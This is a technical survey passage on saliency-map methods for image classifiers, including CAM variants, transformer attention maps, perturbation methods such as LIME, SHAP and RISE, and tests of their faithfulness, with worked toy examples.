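*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) describes the whole family of class activation methods with a single formula, in which each channel has either one weight or a separate weight for every cell. Grad-CAM uses one weight per channel, the average of the gradients over its cells. When the channels feed into global average pooling, all cells of a channel have the same gradient, so averaging does no harm. With other kinds of head, the gradients can vary from cell to cell, and averaging them can put evidence in the wrong place.

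Suppose a 2×2 channel has a 2 in both the top-left and bottom-right cells. The slopes of the logit with respect to those cells are 3 and −1, and the other slopes are zero. If the head is linear, the top-left cell adds 6 to the logit and the bottom-right cell subtracts 2. The average slope over the four cells is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both cells a score of 1 and wrongly marks the bottom-right cell as evidence for the class.

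Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own slope before summing over channels, which gives the correct 6 and −2. This is gradient times input, applied to the feature maps instead of the pixels. They prove that HiResCAM highlights only locations that raise the class score if a single fully connected layer follows the last feature maps, but the proof doesn't cover deeper heads. On photographs, they found that Grad-CAM's maps were often larger and rounder than HiResCAM's, and occasionally too small. In one case, Grad-CAM's map suggested that a network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM's showed that other parts of the image had contributed.

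LayerCAM also uses a separate slope for each cell, but sets negative slopes to zero, so the two cells would get 6 and 0. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, August 2026), a review of 57 methods, reports that this makes maps from shallower layers usable. LayerCAM can then combine their fine detail with the class evidence from deeper layers.

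Grad-CAM++ keeps one weight per channel and addresses a different complaint. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, observed that Grad-CAM often misses some of the objects when a picture contains several of the same class. They explain this with three feature maps of 80 cells, in which 15, 4 and 2 cells are active and have a slope of 1. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest object almost vanishes from the map. Their remedy is to drop negative slopes and take a weighted sum of the rest:

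w_k^c = Σ_ij α_ij^kc · ReLU(∂y_c/∂A^k_ij).

In the illustration, they choose the factors α so that all three objects appear equally bright. For real networks they derive a formula for α, and this is where the argument runs into trouble. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, point out that the derivation tries to determine many unknowns from one equation per class. They also simplify the formula that most software uses to

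α_ij^kc = 1 / (2 + ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij · Σ_ab A^k_ab).

The second term in the denominator is usually tiny, so α stays close to 1/2. For one image, typical values ranged from 0.48 to 0.53. With α fixed at 1/2, the weights in the illustration would be 7.5, 2 and 1. These are in the same proportions as Grad-CAM's weights, so the small object would stay faint.

Lerma and Lucas then tested plain Grad-CAM with the negative slopes removed. They dimmed the parts of each image that a map marked as unimportant and compared the network's probabilities for the correct class. On 4,219 images, Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM by a factor of 1.24, and Grad-CAM without negative slopes beat it by a factor of 1.16. When they computed the slopes from probabilities instead of logits, the factors were 1.27 and 1.25. The advantage of Grad-CAM++ therefore seems to come mostly from dropping negative slopes, which is a much simpler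 change than the one in its derivation.

### Weights from forward passes

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do not use gradients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Score-CAM* that gradients can saturate and that a channel with a large weight may contribute little. In their example, Grad-CAM gave the highest weight to the channel that covered an animal's head. But keeping only that region of the image raised the target score less than keeping only the region covered by either of two channels with lower weights.

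Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales its values to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it, so that only the region where the channel is active stays visible. It runs the network on each masked image and records how far the class score rises above that of a baseline image. A softmax over the channels turns these increases into weights, which Score-CAM uses to combine the feature maps as Grad-CAM does.

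The softmax makes every weight positive, so a region that is evidence against a class can still appear in that class's map. Suppose that in the 2×2 example the cat logit is 1 when only the top-left region is visible and −0.5 when only the bottom-right is. The weights are then 0.82 and 0.18. The bottom-right region stays in the map at 2·0.18 = 0.36, even though it is evidence against "cat", because the final ReLU removes only negative values.

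Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero, runs the remaining layers and uses the fall in the class score as that channel's weight. Removing channel A lowers the cat logit from 0.5 to −0.5, so A's weight is 1. Removing channel B raises the logit from 0.5 to 1, so B's weight is −0.5.

| Method | Weights of A and B | Top-left | Bottom-right | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
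| CAM | 4 and −1 | 4 | −2 | 1 forward |
| Grad-CAM | 1 and −0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 forward, 1 partial backward |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.33 and 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 1 forward, 1 partial backward |
| LayerCAM | 1 and 0, cell by cell | 1 | 0 | 1 forward, 1 partial backward |
| Score-CAM | 0.82 and 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1 forward, then 1 per channel |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 and −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 forward, then 1 partial forward per channel |

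The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, so Score-CAM needs over 500 forward passes for a single map. Wang and colleagues report that its maps preserve the class score better than Grad-CAM's. When they showed the network only the half of each image with the highest map values, the score fell by 31.5% on average with Score-CAM and by 47.8% with Grad-CAM. This test masks the image much as Score-CAM does to choose its weights, so it probably favours Score-CAM.

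Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM lie between the gradient and perturbation families. They build the map from feature maps, as CAM does, but measure a channel's importance by changing something and running the network again. Wang and colleagues describe Score-CAM as a bridge between CAM and perturbation methods. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) puts the CAM methods, including Ablation-CAM, in a third family of "activation-based" methods. Eshghi and colleagues classify Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM as gradient-free or perturbation CAMs.

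### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps at its last layer, but Grad-CAM can use its patch tokens instead. ViT-B/16, a common model, cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches and represents each one by a token, a list of numbers that every layer updates. Arranged in the patches' original positions, the tokens form a 14×14 grid, and each entry in their lists can serve as a channel.

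However, many vision transformers add a "class token" and feed only this token to the head. The patch tokens from the last layer then have no effect on the logits, so their slopes are all zero, and Grad-CAM has to use tokens from an earlier point in the network.

In an attention layer, each token takes in information from all tokens in proportions that add up to 1. The proportions that the class token takes from the patches can be used directly as a heatmap. But the network computes them before the head produces any logit, so a photograph of a cat and a dog has the same attention map whichever of the two classes the user wants to explain. The proportions also don't show whether the information from a patch raised a logit, lowered it or made no difference.

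Attention rollout combines the attention from all the layers. If the class token takes 0.5 of its information from patch 1 in the last layer, and patch 1 takes 0.4 of its information from patch 2 in the layer below, this route adds 0.5·0.4 = 0.2 to the score of patch 2. Rollout sums all such routes by multiplying the layers' attention matrices. It first mixes each matrix with the identity matrix to account for the connections that carry a token past the attention step unchanged. The result still doesn't depend on the class. Eshghi and colleagues add that rollout treats the flow of information as linear, so it leaves out the nonlinear steps between attention layers.

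Relevance methods use gradients to make the map specific to a class. A simple version multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class's logit with respect to that weight, and sets negative products to zero. An attention weight of 0.3 with a gradient of 2 for "cat" and −1 for "dog" counts as 0.6 in the "cat" map and 0 in the "dog" map. The method then averages these products over the attention patterns that each layer computes in parallel, and combines the layers much as rollout does.

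Eshghi and colleagues describe a more elaborate method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, which passes relevance back from the class score through every layer and, like LRP, aims to preserve total relevance. It outperformed maps based on attention alone, but it requires access to the model's internals and separate treatment of each component. MCTformer instead trains a transformer with one class token for each class, so each class token's attention already corresponds to one class.

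### The family in 2026

The review sorts its 57 methods into eight categories.

| Category | Main idea | Example | Recurring weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-based explanations | Weights from gradients or relevance | Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ | Coarse maps, saturated gradients |
| Transformer-based explanations | Relevance passed back through attention | Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method | Complicated paths through the model |
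| Gradient-free and perturbation CAMs | Weights from forward passes or patterns in the feature maps | Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM | Cost, sensitivity to the masks |
| Attention-gradient hybrids | CAMs combined with extra training signals | SEAM, which trains maps to move with the image | Heavy, task-specific training |
| High-resolution CAMs | Several layers or altered images combined | LayerCAM | Amplified noise |
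| Token- and patch-level CAMs | Class tokens or learned prompts | MCTformer | Poor match between tokens and pixels |
| Foundation-model-era methods | Large pretrained models explained, or used to improve maps | gScoreCAM, which maps a written phrase with CLIP | Dependence on wording, inherited bias |
| CNN-specific methods | A changed network or training procedure | The original CAM | Dependence on training and thresholds |

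The corpus covers a selection of publishers and computer vision conferences, so it leaves out preprints and methods published only at general machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS. Within it, Eshghi and colleagues see methods moving away from explaining one class score from one coarse layer. For example, Finer-CAM maps the difference between the logits of two similar classes, and Eigen-CAM uses the dominant pattern in the feature maps instead of a class score.

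Gradient-free methods have also become faster. ReciproCAM, which alters the feature maps one location at a time, reportedly runs 148 times faster than Score-CAM. Quality is harder to compare, because papers differ in the layers, thresholds and tests they use. Newer methods were not consistently better when several methods were put through the same deletion and insertion tests on VGG-16. Eshghi and colleagues still recommend Grad-CAM and its close relatives as a quick first check, mainly because they are fast and easy to apply.

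## How do perturbation methods compute a map?

Perturbation methods alter part of an image, run the model again and score that part by how much the target function changes. If covering a dog's face lowers the "dog" logit from 8 to 3, the face gets a score of 5. Because most of these methods only run the model forward, they also work when the model is behind an online service and its parameters are secret.

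One altered image gives little information, so the methods alter the image many times. They differ mainly in which pixels they hide together and how they combine the results. They also need a fill, the content that replaces the hidden pixels, which plays the same role as the baseline in Integrated Gradients. The toy examples below use a black fill unless otherwise noted.

### Sliding-window occlusion

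*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. These probabilities form a map whose low values mark the important regions. For a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The network predicted "tennis ball" when the face was hidden but a ball was still visible.

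In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map of the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. A network can therefore respond strongly to something that has little effect on its prediction.

The user chooses the size of the window and how far it moves each time. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used a 64×64 window that moved 8 pixels at a time when comparing occlusion with other methods. On a 224×224 image, this gives 21 positions in each direction, so the model runs 441 times.

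In the toy model, hiding one pixel at a time gives the map (0, 0, −0.5, 0) for "cat". Pixels 1 and 2 score zero because when either one turns black, the other keeps h1 at its cap. A window that covers both lowers the cat logit from 2.5 to −0.5. Occlusion therefore detects duplicated evidence only if one window covers all the copies, which is unlikely for features such as the two wheels at opposite ends of a car.

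### LIME

Hiding several regions at once avoids this problem, but the method must then work out how much each region contributed. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which does this with a linear model. LIME first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies of the image, greys out a random selection of superpixels in each and runs the classifier on every copy.

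Next, LIME fits a linear model g that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are visible:

g(z) = w_0 + Σ w_i·z_i,

where z_i is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is grey. The fit minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))²,

where f(z) is the classifier's output for the altered copy. The factor π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original image, since the linear model only has to be accurate near that image. The coefficients w_i are the scores of the superpixels.

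To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues select a limited number of superpixels with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refit the model on only those superpixels. They used ten superpixels to explain the Inception network's predictions, with a separate map for each of its top three classes. Each explanation took around ten minutes on the hardware of the time.

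Suppose that each toy pixel is a superpixel and LIME uses all 16 combinations of visible and hidden pixels, with equal weight. The best linear model for the cat logit is

g(z) = 0.75 + 1.5·z1 + 1.5·z2 − 0.5·z3.

Pixels 1 and 2 now get credit, but g predicts a logit of 3.25 for the full image, while the true value is 2.5. A linear model can't represent a cap, so it spreads the error over all the combinations.

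The coefficients also depend on how the copies are weighted. If almost all the weight goes to copies with at most one hidden pixel, the coefficients approach (0, 0, −0.5, 0), the same as for occlusion. So whether duplicated evidence appears in the map depends on how the user defines "near the original image". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may be too nonlinear for any linear model to fit, even close to the image, and suggest reporting how well g fits the samples.

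The division into superpixels also limits the map, because every pixel in a superpixel gets the same score. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared Quick-Shift, LIME's default algorithm for the division, with alternatives on a malaria classification task and found that the explanations differed. Some behaviour doesn't correspond to any superpixel. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" based on a tint across the whole image.

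### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. For a saliency map, the players are pixels or regions and the payoff is the target function. Start from an image in which every region is hidden, reveal the regions one at a time and credit each with the change in the target when it appears. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

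φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

M is the number of regions, v(S) is the target when only the regions in S are visible, and the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain region i.

In the toy model, pixel 1 appears before pixel 2 in half of the orders and raises the cat logit by 3. In the other half, pixel 2 has already brought h1 to its cap, so pixel 1 adds nothing. Pixel 1's Shapley value is therefore 1.5, and the full map is (1.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0). This map matches the one from Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, and its scores again sum to 2.5.

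Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the scores satisfy completeness, with the fully hidden image as the baseline.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the image gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whichever other features are visible, its score doesn't fall.

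Their theorem takes v(S) as given, so it doesn't determine what should replace the hidden regions. Filling them with mid-grey or white changes the toy map just as those baselines did for Integrated Gradients, and the results are still valid Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide the credit for the output of simple models. One model gave a sickness score of 5 to a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 to a patient with both and 0 to a patient with neither. When both are present, the first symptom to appear adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so each has a Shapley value of 1, the average over the two orders. People's answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with the other methods. This is some evidence that Shapley values divide credit in a way people find natural, but the participants understood these models completely, and nobody understands an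 image classifier that well.

Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for photographs. With 196 patches, the classifier would have to run on 2^196, or about 10^59, combinations of patches. Sampling random orders of the patches gives an approximation, but 100 orders still take nearly 20,000 runs.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, usually needs fewer. It fits a linear model as LIME does, but weights a combination with s visible regions by

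(M − 1) / [ C(M, s)·s·(M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s regions from M. With these weights, the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the fit includes all combinations. In the toy model, combinations with one, two and three visible pixels get weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The weight is infinite when all pixels or none are visible, which forces the linear model to match the classifier exactly in those two cases and removes the error of 3.25 against 2.5. Lundberg and Lee still used 50,000 samples to explain a classifier of small handwritten digits.

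### RISE

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, replaces the regression with an average. Petsiuk and colleagues multiply the image by random masks and define the score of a pixel u as the mean output over the masks that keep it:

S(u) = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M(u) = 1 ].

Here M is a random mask with values of 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its mask value. With N sampled masks, the estimate is

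S(u) ≈ 1/(N·E[M(u)]) · Σ f(x ⊙ M_k)·M_k(u),

so the map is a weighted sum of the masks, and each mask's weight is the class score that the model gave to the masked image.

Hiding pixels independently would produce something like static, and a network may respond to it erratically. A 224×224 image also has far too many possible masks to sample well. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw a 7×7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to slightly more than the image's size, and crop it at a random offset. The enlarged masks have soft edges with values between 0 and 1. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that the score is exactly the mean output with the pixel included only if we ignore these intermediate values.

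If each toy pixel stays visible with a probability of one half, the mean cat logit over all masks is 2.0. Over the masks that keep pixel 1, h1 is always 1 and pixel 3 is visible half the time, so the mean is 3 − 0.25 = 2.75. The RISE map is

(2.75, 2.75, 1.75, 2.0).

The fourth pixel has no effect on the logit but still scores 2.0, the overall average. The third pixel is evidence against "cat", yet its score is positive. The scores make sense only relative to that average, so a reader who takes zero to mean "irrelevant" will misread the map. Subtracting from each pixel's score the mean over the masks that hide it gives (1.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0), which is easier to interpret.

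The high average also makes the map noisy. Suppose the model gave the same output for every mask. With 4,000 simple on/off masks, each pixel would be visible in about 2,000, give or take 32, so the estimated scores would vary by about 1.6% by chance alone. If the real differences between pixels are small, rescaling the map for display can make this variation look like structure. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and report that some maps still had background noise.

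These maps can show which part of an image led a classifier to a wrong class. ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" covered the one black sheep. In a photograph of two birds, ResNet-50 gave "person" a probability of 39%, and the map for "person" mainly highlighted the bird on the left.

RISE can explain any number the model outputs. Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to single words in a captioning model's output. Later methods adapt it to object detectors (D-RISE) and to representations without classes (RELAX).

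### Optimised masks

Instead of averaging over random masks, an optimisation method can search for one informative mask. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, propose two versions of this search. Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse:

minimise λ·Σ(1 − m(u)) + f_c(Φ(x; m)).

The mask m is 1 where the image stays unchanged and 0 where the fill replaces it completely. Φ(x; m) is the altered image, f_c is the score of class c, and λ sets the penalty for removing more of the image. The "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep the score high:

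minimise λ·Σ m(u) − f_c(Φ(x; m)).

The two games can produce different maps. In the toy model with λ = 1, the deletion game removes both pixel 1 and pixel 2, because removing only one leaves the logit unchanged. The preservation game needs to keep only one of them, and either works equally well. Its map can therefore omit evidence that the model could use equally well.

Fong and Vedaldi find the mask by gradient descent, usually with 300 iterations, so their method needs access to the model's internals, unlike most perturbation methods. The search starts from a circular mask in the centre of the image, just large enough to suppress the class score by 99%. The toy model suggests why the starting point matters. If the search started from the unaltered image, the slopes for pixels 1 and 2 would be zero because of saturation, and gradient descent would never begin to remove them.

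The resulting masks often covered only part of an object, such as the face of a Pekinese dog or the upper half of a truck. Another method had highlighted the truck's back bumper. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around the bumper, the probability of the truck's class rose from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper was not evidence for the class. Explicitly altering the image makes it possible to check whether a highlighted region is evidence for the class.

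The result depends on λ, which has no obvious correct value. Fong and Vedaldi later developed extremal perturbations with another colleague to avoid this trade-off. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) describes how this method fixes the mask's area in advance, finds the mask of that size with the greatest effect on the score, and repeats the search for several areas. In the toy model, removing the best two pixels lowers the cat logit by 3, but no single pixel's removal lowers it, which shows that the evidence is duplicated.

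### What should replace the hidden pixels?

Whatever fill is used to cover part of an image, it does not only remove information. A black square over a black ball changes nothing, and a grey square adds four sharp edges that were not in the photograph.

The altered images also fall outside the training distribution, the range of images on which the model was trained. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs has seen few or no photographs with grey squares, so the square itself may affect its output. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region pasted onto a plain background. The classifier may classify it as a balloon because of its outline, whatever the region contains.

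Optimisation makes this worse because it searches for alterations that lower the score. In Fong and Vedaldi's early attempts, one mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky and left the pole in the photograph untouched. Both masks lowered the score, but neither showed which part of the photograph the network normally relies on.

To prevent such results, Fong and Vedaldi computed the mask at low resolution, penalised abrupt changes in it and shifted it randomly by a few pixels during the search. They preferred blur to a constant colour or random noise, because sharp contrasts trigger strange behaviour in the classifier more easily. These measures reduce the problem but favour smooth, compact maps whether or not the evidence is smooth and compact.

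| Fill | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Black or grey | Simple and repeatable | New edges; no effect on regions of the same colour |
| Random noise | Favours no single colour | Unnatural texture |
| Blur | Few new edges | Leaves coarse shapes and colours visible |
| Inpainting | Can look like a real photograph | Depends on what the generative model paints |

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version of occlusion that fills the square with random pixel values. Petsiuk and colleagues observed that blur works badly for small regions because a good classifier can often infer the missing details from the surroundings.

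Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content, such as lawn where a dog was. It comes closest to Lundberg and Lee's definition for SHAP values, in which the output for a partly hidden image is the classifier's average output over all images that agree with the visible part. They approximate this average by assuming that features are independent, which is far from true of neighbouring pixels. Inpainting drops that assumption, but if the visible part shows a lead and a collar, the generative model may paint another dog, and the map will then show little effect from hiding the original one.

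Vision transformers can process any number of patches, so a perturbation method can remove patches from the input instead of filling them in. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, TIS. Removing patches adds no false edges, but a model trained only on complete images may still behave unusually when many patches are missing.

The fill affects the maps, and Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) found in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* that it also significantly affected the scores from tests of saliency maps.

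### How many model runs does a map need?

The plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. Perturbation methods typically take hundreds or thousands of passes.

| Method | Typical number of model runs | Toy map for "cat", black fill |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 441 forward, with the window settings above | (0, 0, −0.5, 0) |
| LIME | 1,000 forward in Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison | (1.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0) with equal weights |
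| Shapley values | 2^M forward if exact; 50,000 samples for handwritten digits | (1.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0) |
| RISE | 4,000–8,000 forward | (2.75, 2.75, 1.75, 2.0) |
| Deletion game | 300 forward and backward | removes pixels 1 and 2 |

A method's computing time depends on both the number of runs and whether they can be done in parallel. The altered images in occlusion, LIME and RISE don't depend on earlier results, so a computer can process many of them at once. The iterations that optimise a mask must run one after another.

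The first three methods also get the scores of all classes from each forward pass. Once RISE has run its 4,000 masks, it needs only one more weighted sum to make a map for each of the other 999 ImageNet classes. Gradient methods and optimised masks need new passes for each class. This reduces the difference in computation for a user who wants maps for many classes.

### Explainers that output the map in one pass

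Another way to reduce the computation is to train a second network, an explainer, that takes an image and outputs its saliency map. Training requires many runs of the classifier, but the explainer then produces each map in a single pass.

Stalder and colleagues trained an explainer that outputs masks for all classes at once. During training, it combines the masks of the classes labelled as present in the image. The classifier then processes two versions of the image, one showing only the area inside the combined mask and the other showing only the rest. The explainer is trained to produce small, smooth masks for which the classifier recognises the correct classes in the first version and is as uncertain as possible about the second.

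The masks had sharper boundaries than those of Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, but this is weak evidence that they show what the classifier used. The explainer's architecture is designed to outline objects, and it learns from the training labels which objects matter. A mask around a whole dog would do reasonably well on the objective even if the classifier relied only on the face. Stalder and colleagues also assume that the classifier performs very well on its training images, since its mistakes would otherwise distort the explainer's training.

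Schinagl and colleagues' method, Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), trains the explainer to rank regions. Its objective comes from deletion and insertion, two tests that remove or restore pixels in order of saliency and track the class's probability. These tests depend only on the order of the scores, and a small change in a score usually leaves that order unchanged. The gradient is then zero, which is a problem for training by gradient descent.

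AHA therefore replaces the strict order with a soft one, in which a region can partly occupy several ranks. It compares each region's score with evenly spaced target values, one per rank, and divides the region among the ranks according to how close its score is to each target. With two regions, the targets are 1 and 0.5. At a temperature setting of 0.1, the first region is assigned 62% to first place if the regions score 0.9 and 0.8, and 92% if they score 1 and 0.5. This example leaves out the random noise that AHA adds during training. These percentages change smoothly with the scores, so the explainer can learn from their gradients.

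The explainer consists of a frozen DINOv3 backbone and a trainable decoder that turns the backbone's output into a map. The decoder also receives an embedding of the class index, which makes the map specific to that class. Each embedding is a list of 1,024 numbers learned separately for each class. "Husky" might be entry 250 in a table of 1,000 such lists. The decoder combines the list with the image's representation at four stages, so different entries produce different maps for the same photograph. The explainer can't produce a map for a class outside the table because that class has no embedding.

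On a single graphics card, AHA took 0.016 seconds to explain a prediction of the ViT-B/16 transformer, about as long as Grad-CAM. TIS took 1.2 seconds, and a method that optimises the order of patches for each image took 13.6 seconds. Training the explainer took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards. Schinagl and colleagues calculate that the time saved makes up for the training time after roughly 1,200 maps compared with the optimisation method and 14,000 compared with TIS.

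Each new classifier needs its own explainer. Schinagl and colleagues showed why by fine-tuning ViT-B/16 on a set of images where every picture of sunglasses contained a small white circle. Its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%, but an explainer trained for the original classifier at first highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses instead of the circle. The map shifted towards the circle only when they adjusted the explainer to the new classifier with up to five gradient steps on the image being explained. A developer who fine-tunes a classifier and keeps the old explainer could easily overlook a shortcut like this circle.

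## Do the maps show what the classifier used for the class in question?

A saliency map for "cat" can mislead by highlighting pixels that had little effect on the cat logit, or by highlighting pixels that did matter but would be highlighted in the same way in a map for "dog". Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model used, and class sensitivity is how much the map changes when the user picks a different class.

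Nobody knows what a trained network relied on, so every test of faithfulness needs a substitute for the right answer. Researchers have tried the network's response to missing pixels, networks with random weights, artificial tasks with a known solution, and outlines drawn by radiologists.

### Removing the highlighted pixels

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced RISE together with two tests, deletion and insertion, which remove or restore pixels in order of saliency. If the map is faithful, deleting the highest-scoring pixels first should make the class probability fall sharply at the start, so a smaller area under the deletion curve is better. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area under its curve is better.

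In the toy model, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline ranks the pixels in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. Blackening them in that order leaves the cat probability at 0.82 after the first pixel, lowers it to 0.18 after the second and third, and brings it to 0.50 after the last. The plain gradient with absolute values puts pixel 3 first and ties the others. If the tie goes in the order 1, 2, 4, the probability rises to 0.95 before it falls to 0.50. Integrated Gradients wins clearly, but only with a black fill:

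| Fill in the deletion test | Area for Integrated Gradients | Area for the plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| White | 0.78 | 0.54 |

With a white fill, replacing pixels 1, 2 and 4 changes nothing because they are already white, so only replacing pixel 3 can lower the probability. The test therefore partly measures whether the map's method and the test define a "missing" pixel the same way. The probability may also drop because the altered images look unnatural rather than because evidence was lost.

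Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a way around this second problem in 2019. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), removes the most salient pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on such images, a large drop in accuracy suggests the removed pixels carried information about the class. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels. VarGrad, which takes the variance of SmoothGrad's noisy gradients instead of their mean, was one of the few that did better.

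Besides requiring extra computation, ROAR tests a retrained network, which is not the one that the maps explain. Suppose pixels 1 and 2 always have the same value, the original network uses only pixel 1, and the map correctly highlights only pixel 1. Removing pixel 1 would not lower accuracy, because the retrained network could learn to use pixel 2, so ROAR would penalise a faithful map. The outline of the removed region can also reveal the class, for example if it has the shape of a dog.

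### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested how much a map changes when the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights of an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet with random ones in 17 stages, from the class scores down to the first layers, and compared the new map with the original after each stage. They also randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

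Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not, even after all the trained weights were gone. The first stage is the most telling because it scrambles the layer that computes the logits. The score for "junco" then has nothing to do with juncos, yet the guided backpropagation map for a photograph of a junco stays the same.

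With gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the ranking of signed scores lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the outline of the bird remained visible after several more stages, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high. Both methods multiply gradients by the pixel values, so part of the photograph survives in the map whatever the network computes. The effect is strongest for digits on a black background.

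In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the Integrated Gradients maps for legitimate ones.

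An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures very similar to those of some saliency methods. For a network with one convolutional layer, the resemblance arises because the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is constant in a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even if the filter is random.

These results counted heavily against guided backpropagation. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that the methods that failed had done better than others on earlier metrics.

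Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of task confounds the weight test. An image of a handwritten digit contains only one object. A trained network's map should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may well highlight it too, because even random filters respond to the only object in the image. The two maps then agree even though the method is working properly. Most ImageNet photographs also show a single, centred object. The task determines both the trained network and the images used for the comparison, so a fair test has to vary the task.

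They therefore built tasks where the right map should differ from that of a random network:

- **Half digits:** the network has to detect whether the bottom half of a digit is missing.
- **Digits with shapes:** each image contains a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learns to name the digit and another to name the modification, both with 99% accuracy.
- **Pairs of photographs:** an espresso might appear next to a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. A ResNet-18 network reached about 77% accuracy.

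In all three, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the last two the maps highlighted the relevant object. The plain gradient did equally well.

This is a good answer to the charge that guided backpropagation ignores the network altogether. It helps less with an ordinary photograph of one object, where the map still looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything. The experiments also compare different networks, so they don't show whether the method can distinguish two classes of the same network. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug a model with a method that is independent of it. They conclude that passing the test means little, since so many methods can pass it on a suitable task.

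### Artificial tasks with a known answer

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, controlled what the network uses. Their benchmark, SMERF, consists of 64×64 images with up to three white objects on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They chose a labeling rule, trained a network and tested it on every combination of objects. Near-perfect accuracy on all of them meant that the network had learned the intended rule, so they knew which objects a correct map should highlight.

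Two of the seven rules depend on a single object, and the other five depend on interactions between objects. In one of those five, for example, the large box determines the label if the small box is present, and otherwise the letter does. The main score is the share of the map's total that falls on the relevant objects, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success.

With the single-object rules, most methods passed on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation did not. Scores fell as more irrelevant objects appeared in the image, although the rule stayed the same. With the interacting rules, Integrated Gradients, LRP and a related method called DeepLIFT narrowly reached 0.5 on average, and Grad-CAM's score dropped further. Only one variant of LRP, on one rule, succeeded on every combination of objects.

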